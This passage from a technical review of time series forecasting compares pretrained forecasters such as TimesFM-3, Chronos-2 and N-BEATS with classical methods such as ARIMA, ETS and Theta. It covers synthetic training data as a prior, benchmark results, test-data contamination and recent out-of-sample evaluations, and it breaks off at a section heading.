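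To explain how a network with fixed weights can adapt to a series it wasn't trained on, Oreshkin and colleagues describe forecasting as two nested loops. The inner loop fits a model to one series, as when Holt's method estimates the lemonade shop's level and slope. Classical methods have only this loop, because an analyst has already chosen the fitting rules. A network also has an outer loop, its training, which adjusts the fitting rules until they produce good forecasts across thousands of series.

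In N-BEATS, the blocks carry out the inner loop. As they subtract their backcasts, they build up a running total from the input window alone, and this total differs from series to series. It has the same role as the estimated level and slope in Holt's method.

The evidence for this idea is stronger than in the original N-BEATS paper because all the blocks shared the same weights, so extra blocks added steps but no parameters. Going from one block to about 30 reduced the error from 20.40 to 18.82 on tourism and from 12.60 to 12.44 on M3. Giving each block its own weights changed little. Still, these results show only that repeating the step helps, and on M3 one block was almost as accurate as about 30.

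If this reading is right, whoever picks the training series takes over part of the analyst's job. Oreshkin and colleagues assume that the training collection is representative of the series the model will forecast.

### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google Research released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe its design, and Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, add details from the released files. It is a transformer with about 330 million parameters. Given the shop's 36 months of sales, it works as follows:

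1. It normalises the series, using a version of the instance normalisation described earlier.
2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values. The 36 months fill one patch and four places of another, and the model pads the rest with zeros that it then ignores.
3. A small network turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, called a token. The model adds blank tokens for the months to come.
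4. The tokens pass through 20 transformer layers. Some layers let each token draw on earlier tokens of the same series. Others let it draw on related series, such as sales of ice-cream cones, if the user has supplied any.
5. The model fills in the blank tokens all at once and turns them into forecasts, in patches of 64 steps. For each step it gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The median serves as the point forecast.

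Nothing in this procedure specifies a 12-month period, and a patch of 32 months does not cover a whole number of years, so the model has to infer the season from the values. Ebrahim and colleagues tested whether supplying the month of the year, as a sine and a cosine, improved forecasts of simulated monthly series. The error rose in seven of eight cases, for instance from a MASE of 1.124 to 1.194. Still, TimesFM-3 may not have found the season perfectly without the month. On one of the two simulated processes, an automatic ARIMA that received the correct period was more than 20% more accurate once it had four years of data.

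TimesFM-3 handles trend partly in preprocessing and leaves seasonality to the training data. Its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists the normalisation as "Iterative RevIN", and Ebrahim and colleagues report that this includes linear detrending of strongly trending inputs. Detrending is one of the oldest preprocessing steps in forecasting, and this model with 330 million parameters still uses it. The likely reason is that a network with a long enough window must extrapolate to forecast trend but not to forecast seasonality.

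The model's pretraining data contain more than a trillion time points. Google Research lists a public collection assembled for pretraining, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and "synthetic and augmented data". Most of what the model learned about seasonality may well come from real series, since page views have weekly and yearly patterns. The published descriptions do not give the share of synthetic data. According to Sprangers and colleagues, Google's researchers generated about three million series for the original TimesFM from autoregressive processes, seasonal patterns, trends and steps, and gave them a fifth of the weight in training.

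### Writing a prior as training data

Model designers generate synthetic series mainly because real ones are scarce. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) says that public time series data is limited compared with text, and that synthetic data is a core component of the leading models.

*ForecastPFN* (2023) shows most clearly why such data amount to a prior. It is a prior-data fitted network, which learns only from artificial data. The designer writes down a probability distribution over possible kinds of series. A computer draws one kind at random, generates a series of that kind, hides the end of it and trains the network to forecast the hidden part. Then it starts again with a new draw. The network $q$ learns to minimise

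$$\mathbb E_{D\sim p(D)}\Big[\sum_{t>\ell}\big(y_t-q(t,D_{\text{in}})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $p(D)$ is the designer's distribution and $D_{\text{in}}$ is the visible part of the series, up to time $\ell$. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, $\mathbb E[y_t\mid D_{\text{in}}]$. A perfectly trained network would therefore average over all the futures that the designer's distribution allows, giving more weight to those that fit the visible past. This is what Bayesian statisticians mean by forecasting with a prior.

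Suppose a designer generates only two kinds of training series, those whose trend continues and those whose trend stops after the last visible month. The shop's sales for the next December would be 1,323 bottles in the first case and 1,215 in the second. If both kinds are equally common in training and fit the shop's history equally well, the best forecast is 1,269, the same as Theta's. If three trends continue for every one that stops, the best forecast rises to 1,296. The mix of training series therefore controls how much of the trend the forecast carries forward, as $\phi$ does in the damped trend method.

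Amazon's *Chronos* (2024) introduced KernelSynth, a generator of synthetic time series that many later models have used. It draws curves from a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values at any set of times follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, $\kappa(t,t')$, gives the covariance between the values at times $t$ and $t'$ and so determines what the curves look like. A linear kernel produces straight lines with random slopes, a periodic kernel produces random patterns that repeat, and an RBF kernel produces curves that wander smoothly. KernelSynth picks a few kernels at random, combines them by random addition and multiplication, and draws one series from the Gaussian process with the combined kernel.

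Here is one such draw. Suppose KernelSynth picks a periodic kernel with a period of twelve months, $\kappa_{12}$, and then the linear kernel $tt'$ twice, and joins them with a times sign followed by a plus sign:

$$\tilde\kappa(t,t')=\kappa_{12}(t,t')\,tt'+tt'.$$

Every series with this kernel has the form $x(t)=t\,(a+g(t))$, where $a$ is a random slope and $g$ is a random pattern that repeats every twelve months. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 over three years. Say the random draw gives $a=1.1$ and sets $g$ to −0.6 in January, 0.1 in April, 0.8 in July and −0.2 in October:

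| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Year 2 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Year 3 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 1.64 | 0.85 |

As the series grows, the gap between January and July grows from 0.36 to 1.29. This is multiplicative seasonality, as in the lemonade shop. If the seasonal pattern were added to the trend instead of multiplied by it, the gap would have stayed the same size. Someone created this series without real sales data, based on their view that a forecaster is likely to encounter trends, repeating patterns and their products.

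The choice of periods is the most concrete part of that view. *Reverso* (2026) lists 19 periods, including 24 and 168 for daily and weekly cycles in hourly data, 7 and 365 for daily data, and 52, 12 and 4 for weekly, monthly and quarterly data. The list includes every season length that Smyl set by hand for ES-RNN. But Smyl specified which length applied to each series, while a network trained on Reverso's data has to infer from the input window which period applies, if any.

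One in ten of the series used to train Chronos came from KernelSynth. The rest came from TSMixup, which takes weighted averages of up to three real series, though about a third of its outputs are single, unmixed series. The network received no dates and no sampling frequency. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's successor, which can forecast several related series together. All of its multivariate training data are synthetic, because there were too few real collections of related series. The generators include KernelSynth, as well as autoregressive and exponential smoothing models, which here produce series instead of forecasting them.

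### Models that train on no real series

ForecastPFN generated its training series by combining simple trends and seasonal patterns with random noise. TabPFN-TS uses TabPFN, a network trained on synthetic tables, and treats forecasting as filling in the missing column of a table whose rows are dates. The table also has hand-designed columns, such as a running count and the month of the year, so part of the seasonal prior comes from the inputs.

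Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of generators in *TempoPFN*, including simulated audio and stochastic differential equations, which describe how a random quantity drifts and fluctuates in continuous time. They call each generator a prior. Sprangers and colleagues report that on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, the model surpassed most models trained on real data.

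The most telling example is *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on about a billion series from SarSim0, a seasonal ARIMA simulator. The networks contain no ARIMA model, but all their training data came from one. Oreshkin, who led the work on N-BEATS, had argued in 2019 that a network needs no statistical model.

Simulating ARIMA is harder than it sounds. If the coefficients are random, many series explode. With the rule $y_t=1.1\,y_{t-1}$, for example, a shock grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The researchers therefore drew the roots of the equation inside the region where shocks fade and worked back to the coefficients. They then combined pairs of series, so that a slow cycle $e_t$, such as the week, changes the size of a fast one $b_t$, such as the day:

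$$y_t=(1+\omega e_t)\,b_t .$$

Here $\omega$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The last step added bursts, spikes and other irregular noise.

The same three kinds of network were trained on data from different generators. Each score is the network's MASE on GIFT-Eval divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so a score below 1 means the network was more accurate.

| Network | SarSim0 | KernelSynth | ForecastPFN's generator | Real data |
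|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.849 | 0.978 | 1.354 | 0.937 |
| PatchTST | 0.837 | 0.977 | 1.346 | 0.848 |
| Chronos | 0.878 | 0.987 | 1.575 | 0.892 |

In the real-data results, N-BEATS and PatchTST were trained separately on each dataset in the benchmark, while Chronos is Amazon's released small version, a tenth of whose training data was synthetic. What these forecasters learned depended far more on the artificial series than on the architecture. Changing the generator moved N-BEATS's error by 59%, while the error in the SarSim0 column varied by at most 5% between networks. The comparison is a little unfair to KernelSynth, which is so slow that the researchers could generate only 10 million series with it.

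On the M competition and tourism data, N-BEATS did better with ForecastPFN's generator (a plain MASE of 0.979) than with KernelSynth (1.033). The generator's simple trends and seasons evidently suit business series better than they suit the mixed data in GIFT-Eval. A prior built into training data, like one built into a formula, can therefore fit some fields and not others.

Removing SarSim0's step for combining two cycles raised N-BEATS's error from 0.849 to 0.913 on GIFT-Eval and from 0.869 to 0.941 on the competition data. Removing the added noise changed the error by about 1%. Combining cycles builds in what people already knew about many series, which is that they have cycles within cycles, such as daily patterns that differ between weekdays and weekends.

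### Changing the share of synthetic data

Most designers mix real and synthetic series. *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the proportions matter by training small versions of Chronos and of Moirai, a Salesforce model, on a million windows of 1,024 values each. The total stayed fixed, so synthetic windows, drawn equally from 11 generators, replaced real ones. The scores are again MASE on GIFT-Eval relative to the seasonal naive forecast, averaged over three runs.

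| Real share | Synthetic share | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.172 | 1.052 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.984 | 1.052 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.012 | 1.019 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.100 | 1.044 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.058 | 1.165 |

Compared with real data alone, the best mixture of real and synthetic data reduced Moirai's error by 16% but Chronos's by only 3%. Purely synthetic data were better than purely real data for Moirai and worse for Chronos. Moirai did worse with a quarter real data than with none, for no obvious reason.

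The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the synthetic series, because the researchers excluded real series with fewer than 1,024 values. A monthly series would need 85 years to reach that length, so the real data must have contained almost no monthly, quarterly or yearly series, though the benchmark includes them. Some of the benefit may have come from patterns that short real series could also have supplied. Similarly, Sprangers and colleagues note that the original TimesFM's synthetic series helped with sampling frequencies that were rare in the real data but made little difference on the hourly transformer readings.

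A shortage of real series can't fully explain why synthetic data helps. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) pretrained N-BEATS on a collection of 1.58 billion series, and adding synthetic data still lowered the model's probabilistic error by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108. Chronos improved most consistently when about 10% of its training data was synthetic.

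The kind of synthetic data matters at least as much as the amount. When Nagpal and colleagues trained Moirai on one generator at a time, its error ranged from 1.049 with KernelSynth to 1.659 with the worst generator. Exponential smoothing was the second-best generator for Moirai, with an error of 1.154, but it gave Chronos an error of 2.694, more than twice what Chronos achieved with its best generator. A prior in the data therefore helps only if the network can learn from it, and nobody yet has a rule for predicting when it will. Mixing all 11 generators was a safe choice for both models.

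### Leaving out the daily cycle

Sprangers and colleagues at Nixtla provide the clearest evidence about seasonality. They trained a small neural network and a set of boosted trees only on artificial series, produced by generators they had developed, and tested the models on M4. The models did acceptably on most frequencies but very badly on hourly data, where the network's error was 2.3 to 5.4 times that of the seasonal naive forecast.

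Every periodic generator in the hourly collection had the right period, 24, but few generators were periodic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical strength of the daily pattern was 0.03 in the artificial training series and 0.92 in M4's hourly series. Adding time-of-day and day-of-week patterns to the same training series, with no other changes, raised the typical strength to 0.60. The error fell by 43% to 62% for the network and by 52% to 63% for the trees, whatever the length of the history.

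Both models received the last 48 hours as input, but without training on daily cycles, they did not use the repetition between the two days. (The weekly cycle can't have helped much, because it doesn't fit into 48 hours.) The input window must contain the pattern, as the 2018 networks showed, but the network must also have learned from series in which yesterday's pattern was a good guide to today's. Even with the cycles added, the errors were 1.3 to 2.5 times those of the seasonal naive forecast, which has the period built in.

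In the same experiments, artificial data acted as a prior should, with its advantage fading as real data accumulated. When each daily, monthly or quarterly series had only a few dozen observations, the network trained only on artificial data had 26% to 34% lower error than the same network trained on the M4 series. With the full histories, it had 7% to 17% higher error. The advantage disappeared between 84 and 317 observations per series, depending on the frequency.

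These were tiny, untuned models with under 200,000 weights. Other omissions raised errors far less. Removing all the classical generators, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, raised errors on the other frequencies by only about 2%. In TempoPFN, a model some 200 times larger, removing a single generator raised the error by between 2% and 26%, so the small effects may not carry over to larger models.

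### Is a prior in the data still a prior?

There is a good case that synthetic training data is a form of prior knowledge. People chose Reverso's 19 periods and decided that KernelSynth should multiply trends by seasons. The conditional mean in ForecastPFN's objective depends on such choices just as a Bayesian forecast depends on its prior, and the hourly experiment shows what happens when a choice is wrong. *GAS-PFN* (2026) calls the synthetic data "an explicit modeling choice" that can carry domain assumptions, and builds the layout of road networks into its artificial traffic data.

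The opposing view is that writing one broad prior is fundamentally different from tailoring a model to each dataset. Smyl chose season lengths, dilations and penalties separately for six data frequencies. SarSim0 is a single simulator for all series, and varying its settings hardly changed the results. A user with a new series doesn't have to set anything. A network trained on the simulated series also learns the fitting procedure, which classical forecasters had to invent for each model. That may be why networks trained on simulated ARIMA series beat automatic ARIMA on GIFT-Eval, though not on the M competition and tourism data.

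Pretrained forecasters are good evidence that nobody needs to supply assumptions about trend and seasonality again for each new dataset. They provide little evidence that networks can do without such assumptions, because most of the leading models have them in their training data, and TimesFM-3 also has one in its preprocessing. Still, designers don't strictly have to write these assumptions down. The zero-shot N-BEATS of 2020 was trained only on real series, and in Nagpal and colleagues' test, Chronos trained on real data alone came within about 3% of its best mixture. In those cases, the designers influenced what the model learned about trend and seasonality only by choosing which series to collect.

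When the prior moves into the training data, users can no longer correct it easily. In five-minute data, a daily cycle lasts 288 steps, a period missing from Reverso's list. A Holt-Winters user can set the period to 288, but a pretrained forecaster usually has no such setting, so its user depends on the training data having included that cycle or one similar enough.

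## Pretrained forecasters against classical methods on unseen data

Pretrained forecasters lead the classical methods on the main public benchmarks, but the size of their lead depends on the test data. On series recorded in 2026, they were clearly more accurate in five of seven groups and had no advantage in the other two. On simulated seasonal data, automatic ARIMA was more accurate than Google's TimesFM-3 with four years of history but much less accurate with two.

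### The benchmark standings

On GIFT-Eval, the overall score is the geometric mean of a method's errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast over the benchmark's 97 tasks. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster of that name, lists scores for released zero-shot models as of September 2026. These are some of them:

| Model | Parameters | Relative MASE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.667 |
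| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.687 |
| Toto-2.0, largest version | 2.45 billion | 0.696 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.698 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 million | 0.705 |
| TempoPFN | 38 million | 0.788 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 1.000 |

The full leaderboard is much longer. *TW3Cast* (2026) counted 129 complete entries on 14 September, including fine-tuned models and ensembles.

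The only classical method in the $t_0$ table is seasonal naive, which is a weak baseline. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic ARIMA had 0.72 times the error of seasonal naive, and TimesFM-3 had 0.71 times. A model that scores about 0.7 relative to seasonal naive may therefore be much better than good classical methods or barely better.

*fev-bench* (2025) introduced a second benchmark, with 100 tasks and stronger classical baselines, including an ensemble of automatic ETS, ARIMA and Theta. It reports each method's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other methods that the method wins. Ansari and colleagues report a win rate for Chronos-2 that is 41.6 percentage points higher than the classical ensemble's. Part of this lead comes from related series and extra inputs, such as planned promotions, which 68 of the tasks provide. When Chronos-2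 forecasts each series alone, its win rate falls by 10.7 points but is still about 31 points higher than the ensemble's.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares 29 methods on fev-bench and ranks its own model sixth, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. All six models are pretrained. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides benchmark series into eight kinds, and TimesFM-3 ranks first on at least five of them in every collection the paper examines. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, however, TimesFM-3's error is never more than 6% lower than Toto-2.0's.

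### Are the classical opponents too weak?

Hyndman (2026) argues in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to make them more accurate in general. His main objection comes from a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers on pretrained models often leave out the classical benchmarks, tune them badly, or use single methods where the original studies used ensembles.

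A result from Ebrahim and colleagues shows that the implementation of a classical method can change how it compares with a pretrained model. They ran automatic ETS on simulated seasonal series of 96 months in two software packages. Its MASE was 2.41 in StatsForecast and 1.04 in R's forecast package, because StatsForecast had estimated a seasonal smoothing parameter near zero. TimesFM-3 scored 1.12 on the same series, so its error was 53% lower than that of ETS in StatsForecast and 8% higher than that of ETS in R.

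This objection is weaker against fev-bench, which includes a classical ensemble. But a benchmark that runs thousands of series through automatic software won't catch every failure of this kind. Hyndman recommends that organisations compare methods on their own data, with forecasts starting on several dates.

### How much does contamination help?

Contamination means that the test data, or data closely related to them, were in a model's training set. Hyndman cites an audit by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Each of the other 94% had appeared in at least one model's training data, but a typical model may have trained on only some of them.

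*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked the documented training sources of six models against 137 datasets. It found 9% of the datasets in the sources for TimesFM 2.0, 14% for Chronos, 85% for Moirai 2 and 96% for the first Moirai. Many of the 137 datasets come from a collection intended for pretraining, so a high share does not prove that a model trained on test data.

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (November 2026) measured the benefit of contamination directly, using daily rainfall records from the United States. Chronos's training files contain records from some of the rain gauges but not from their neighbours in the same network. Yang and colleagues compared 299 windows from gauges in the training files with 300 from the neighbouring gauges, all from 2010 to 2014. Each window had 512 days of history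 and 64 days to forecast.

The comparison could not use MASE, because about 73% of days were dry and the median forecast was usually zero. It used cross-entropy instead, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the rainfall that followed. If contamination had helped Chronos, it should have done better on the gauges whose records it had trained on. It did slightly worse on them, partly because their rainfall was harder to predict. After an adjustment for difficulty, it still did about 2% worse. The upper limit on any benefit from contamination was between 5% and 6%.

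To find out why the effect was so small, the researchers continued training six models on a dataset in which they had planted copies of rainfall windows. The smaller of two Chronos models had to train on an exact copy about 20 times before its forecasts of that window improved detectably. The larger one needed 8 to 10 repetitions, and a version of TimesFM needed about 9. A small version of Moirai showed no effect after 320 repetitions. The researchers estimated that Chronos's original training had covered each day of a gauge's record only about once.

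This is good evidence about Chronos and rainfall, but it may not apply elsewhere. The study could reliably detect only a benefit of 11.5% or more. TimesFM also responded to near-copies of a window, while Chronos barely did. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with larger effects. Meyer and colleagues found that adding correlated series from the same dates to a small transformer's training data changed its error by about 12% on average. GIFT-Eval reports that Moirai did worse on most of the affected datasets when it was retrained without the benchmark's training data.

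A benefit of a few percent could change the ranking at the top of GIFT-Eval, where TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 are less than 5% apart, but it is too small to explain a 30% lead over the seasonal naive forecast.

A model's scores on old and new data can't be compared directly, because one period may be easier to forecast than the other. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from 2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than earlier rainfall because the rainfall pattern had changed. The difference was about twice the gap they were studying. Tests on new data therefore have to compare different methods on the same series.

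### TimesFM-3 on nine known processes

Simulation is another way to avoid contamination, because the series do not exist until the experiment begins. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from nine processes. Six follow ARIMA or exponential smoothing formulas, one of them with changing volatility. The other three are a sudden jump in level, growth that gradually saturates, and demand that is zero in most periods. They generated 200 series for each of the 36 combinations of process and length (24, 48, 96 or 200 observations), or 7,200 in total. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 received only the past values, while the classical methods also received the length of the season.

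For each combination, the researchers divided each method's average MASE by that of the most accurate method, so a ratio of 1 means the method was the most accurate.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio, excluding seasonal series of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
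| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was usually close to the best method and never far behind it, while every classical method failed badly somewhere. This reliability is valuable to a company with thousands of different series and nobody to inspect them. Automatic ARIMA was still competitive with TimesFM-3 and did better in nine of the 20 combinations where the two differed significantly.

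Other pretrained models were much less consistent, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex and 2.75 for Chronos-2. When the researchers drew the parameters of every process at random, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56.

Theta did worst on a seasonal ARIMA process whose yearly pattern drifts over time. The cause was a wrong prior, since the preprocessing estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history. Theta's forecasts got worse with more data, as MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 months to 4.16 with 200.

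On the intermittent series, TimesFM-3 beat all the general-purpose classical methods on MASE, but a constant forecast of zero beat TimesFM-3, because most values were zero and forecasts near the median score best on MASE. A shop that used such forecasts to order stock would keep running out. When the researchers averaged TimesFM-3's quantiles to get a mean forecast, it was about as accurate as the average of past demand.

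### A correct model may be impossible to estimate

The seasonal ARIMA process is the most informative test of priors, because automatic ARIMA has the right formula for it. With 48, 96 and 200 months of history, automatic ARIMA was 22%, 21% and 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. With 24 months, TimesFM-3 was 42% more accurate (a MASE of 1.32 against 2.28).

A model is correct if it can represent the process that produced the data, and estimable if there are enough data to determine its parameters. Two years of monthly data contain only two observations of each calendar month, and automatic ARIMA chose a seasonal model for none of these short series. The researchers had predicted that correct classical models would have their largest advantage on the shortest histories, but the opposite happened.

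The same thing happened to exponential smoothing on series that an exponential smoothing process had generated. With 24 months of data, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. The software chooses the form with the lowest corrected Akaike criterion:

$$\text{AICc}=-2\log L+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the past data, $n$ the number of observations and $k$ the number of quantities to estimate. A model with a trend and a monthly season has $k=17$: three smoothing parameters, a starting level and slope, eleven free seasonal values and the size of the noise. Simple exponential smoothing has $k=3$. With 24 observations, the penalty terms add up to 136 for the seasonal model and 7 for the simple one. To overcome this difference, the seasonal model would need a squared error on past data more than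 200 times smaller. With 48 observations, it would need to be only about 2.7 times smaller.

With two years of data, the penalty against fitting noise therefore rules out a seasonal component. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem because its twelve-month period is fixed in advance and it has nothing to estimate. On the seasonal ARIMA series, it beat TimesFM-3 at every length, with MASE scores of 1.01 to 1.05, compared with 1.12 to 1.32 for TimesFM-3. For this process, using the known monthly frequency of the data gave more accurate forecasts than using the pretrained model.

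Ebrahim and colleagues also withheld this knowledge in a version with random parameters, where the classical methods used the twelve-month period only if a statistical test found seasonality. The test needs at least three years of data, so on two-year histories the seasonal naive forecast just repeated the last value. Its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.09 to 4.26, while TimesFM-3 scored 1.45. A prior about the period therefore helped greatly on short series, and TimesFM-3 could recover most of that benefit from the data alone.

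### Forecasts more than two years ahead

TimesFM-3's consistency did not extend to long horizons. The researchers generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps. In one case, growth had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began. The true level stayed flat, but by the last step TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98, a decline nobody has explained. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, against 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

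Even without this process, TimesFM-3's worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for automatic ARIMA. But TimesFM-3 was typically slightly closer to the best method than ARIMA was.

### Long M4 series and recent economic data

Real series mix patterns in ways that a simulation does not reproduce. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 of the M4 competition's monthly series with at least 120 months of history and forecast the official test period. They also scored the original entries on the same series.

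| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in M4 | 0.831 |
| ES-RNN, winner of M4 | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.900 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |

Four entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model in the test. However, FFORMA and ES-RNN were trained on the other M4 series, while TimesFM-3 forecast each series without training on M4. The margins were also small, and ten methods, including TimesFM-3 and the classical combination, had average ranks across the series that were too close to separate statistically.

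M4 has been public for years, so pretrained forecasters may have seen its test data in training. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data exclude M4's monthly series, but the original Chronos trained on those series, except for their last 18 months.

The researchers also shortened the histories. These are MASE scores:

| History used | TimesFM-3 | Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | Automatic ARIMA |
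|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.046 | 1.096 | 1.175 |
| Last 48 months | 0.961 | 0.955 | 1.019 |
| Last 96 months | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.979 |
| All (median 281) | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.939 |

As in the simulation, TimesFM-3 was ahead with two years of data, but the classical combination matched it with four years or more. Automatic ARIMA did not overtake TimesFM-3 on these real series, so ARIMA's large lead on simulated seasonal data probably overstates how much its formula helps on real data, where no formula is exactly right.

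To test TimesFM-3 on data it could not have memorised, the researchers used 101 monthly American economic series. Every method received the 20 years of data to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, well after TimesFM-3's documented real training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the classical combination scored 0.556 and TimesFM-3 0.607, though the differences were not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

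### Seven groups of series from 2026

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested 13 methods on forecasts starting on 1 January 2026. Four were classical, six were pretrained, and three, including N-BEATS, were trained separately on each group of series.

The paper states that every pretrained model came out before the forecast date. This is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026 (Jain and Sen). Its documented page-view training data end in November 2023, so it probably did not train on the test period, but the release date can't guarantee this. The table therefore shows TimesFM-3 separately. Scores are MASE, with the best method named in brackets.

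| Group | Best classical | N-BEATS | Best pretrained before 2026 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 | 0.695 (TimesFM-2.5) | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.326 | 1.089 (TimesFM-2.5) | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.819 | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | 0.623 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | 1.069 |
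| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | 0.901 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | 2.418 |

Pretrained models won the first five groups by 12% to 28%, and removing TimesFM-3 hardly changes this. Theta ranked first on electricity, although several pretrained models did not differ significantly from it. On exchange rates, no two of the 13 methods differed significantly.

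N-BEATS beat the best classical method in four groups, by 6% to 12%. It was 10% worse on monthly page views and 17% worse on electricity, and its apparent loss on exchange rates was too small to distinguish from noise. The monthly page views have the fewest observations of the three Wikipedia groups, and the electricity group has only 46 series, so a shortage of training data may explain both losses. The best pretrained model beat N-BEATS in every group, but only by 1% on air quality. A generic network trained on a few hundred related series can therefore beat good classical methods without being given a trend or seasonal pattern, and pretraining usually improves its accuracy.

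The study could have used stronger classical methods. It included no classical ensemble, and it modeled the weekly series without yearly seasonality because the ARIMA search at a period of 52 ran out of memory. The missing seasonality may have inflated the 28% gain on weekly page views. Adding an ensemble would be unlikely to close gaps of 12% or more, since combining three classical methods on M4 improved on automatic ARIMA by less than 3%.

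*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight pretrained and four classical methods on ten continuously updated datasets, using data as they arrived. On squared error, the pretrained TimesFM-2.5 had an average rank of 3.3 out of 12, compared with 7.5 for ARIMA. Toto-1.0, also pretrained, came last at 10.7, behind the seasonal naive forecast. On scores for the whole predicted distribution, ARIMA was ahead of TimesFM-2.5, with average ranks of 8.7 and 9.2. Pretraining alone did not guarantee an advantage over simple methods, and the comparison did not include Theta or a classical ensemble.

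### Do pretrained models win mainly on familiar kinds of data?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected pretrained models to gain most on series with a particular kind of structure. They measured how seasonal and how irregular each group was, but neither property explained the results. Weather was the most seasonal group and showed a middling gain, while exchange rates were as irregular as page views and showed no gain. But their seasonality measure could not detect a yearly pattern in the weekly data because they had set the period to 1.

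They favor the explanation that the models had seen similar data in training. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data, and the gains were largest on Wikipedia. To separate the effect of familiar data from the difficulty of the series, they ranked the six pretrained models against one another on the same series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places above the Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places above them elsewhere. The difference was statistically clear but small.

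Testing on later dates ensures that a model has not memorised the answers, but the model may still have learned how page views usually behave. The rainfall study could not measure the effect of such familiarity either, because Chronos had learned about American weather in general from many sources. Yang and colleagues say it is debatable whether this familiarity should count as contamination, since learning about a field is the purpose of pretraining.

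Familiarity explains the small difference between the two families better than it explains the large gap between pretrained and classical methods. Even the weakest Chronos model in the test beat the best classical method on daily page views by 15%. Pretrained models may also do better here because they have learned from many series with sudden bursts of attention, such as those after a film release. Still, a forecaster whose data resemble nothing in the public archives has less reason to expect gains like those on Wikipedia.

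### How much history before classical methods catch up?

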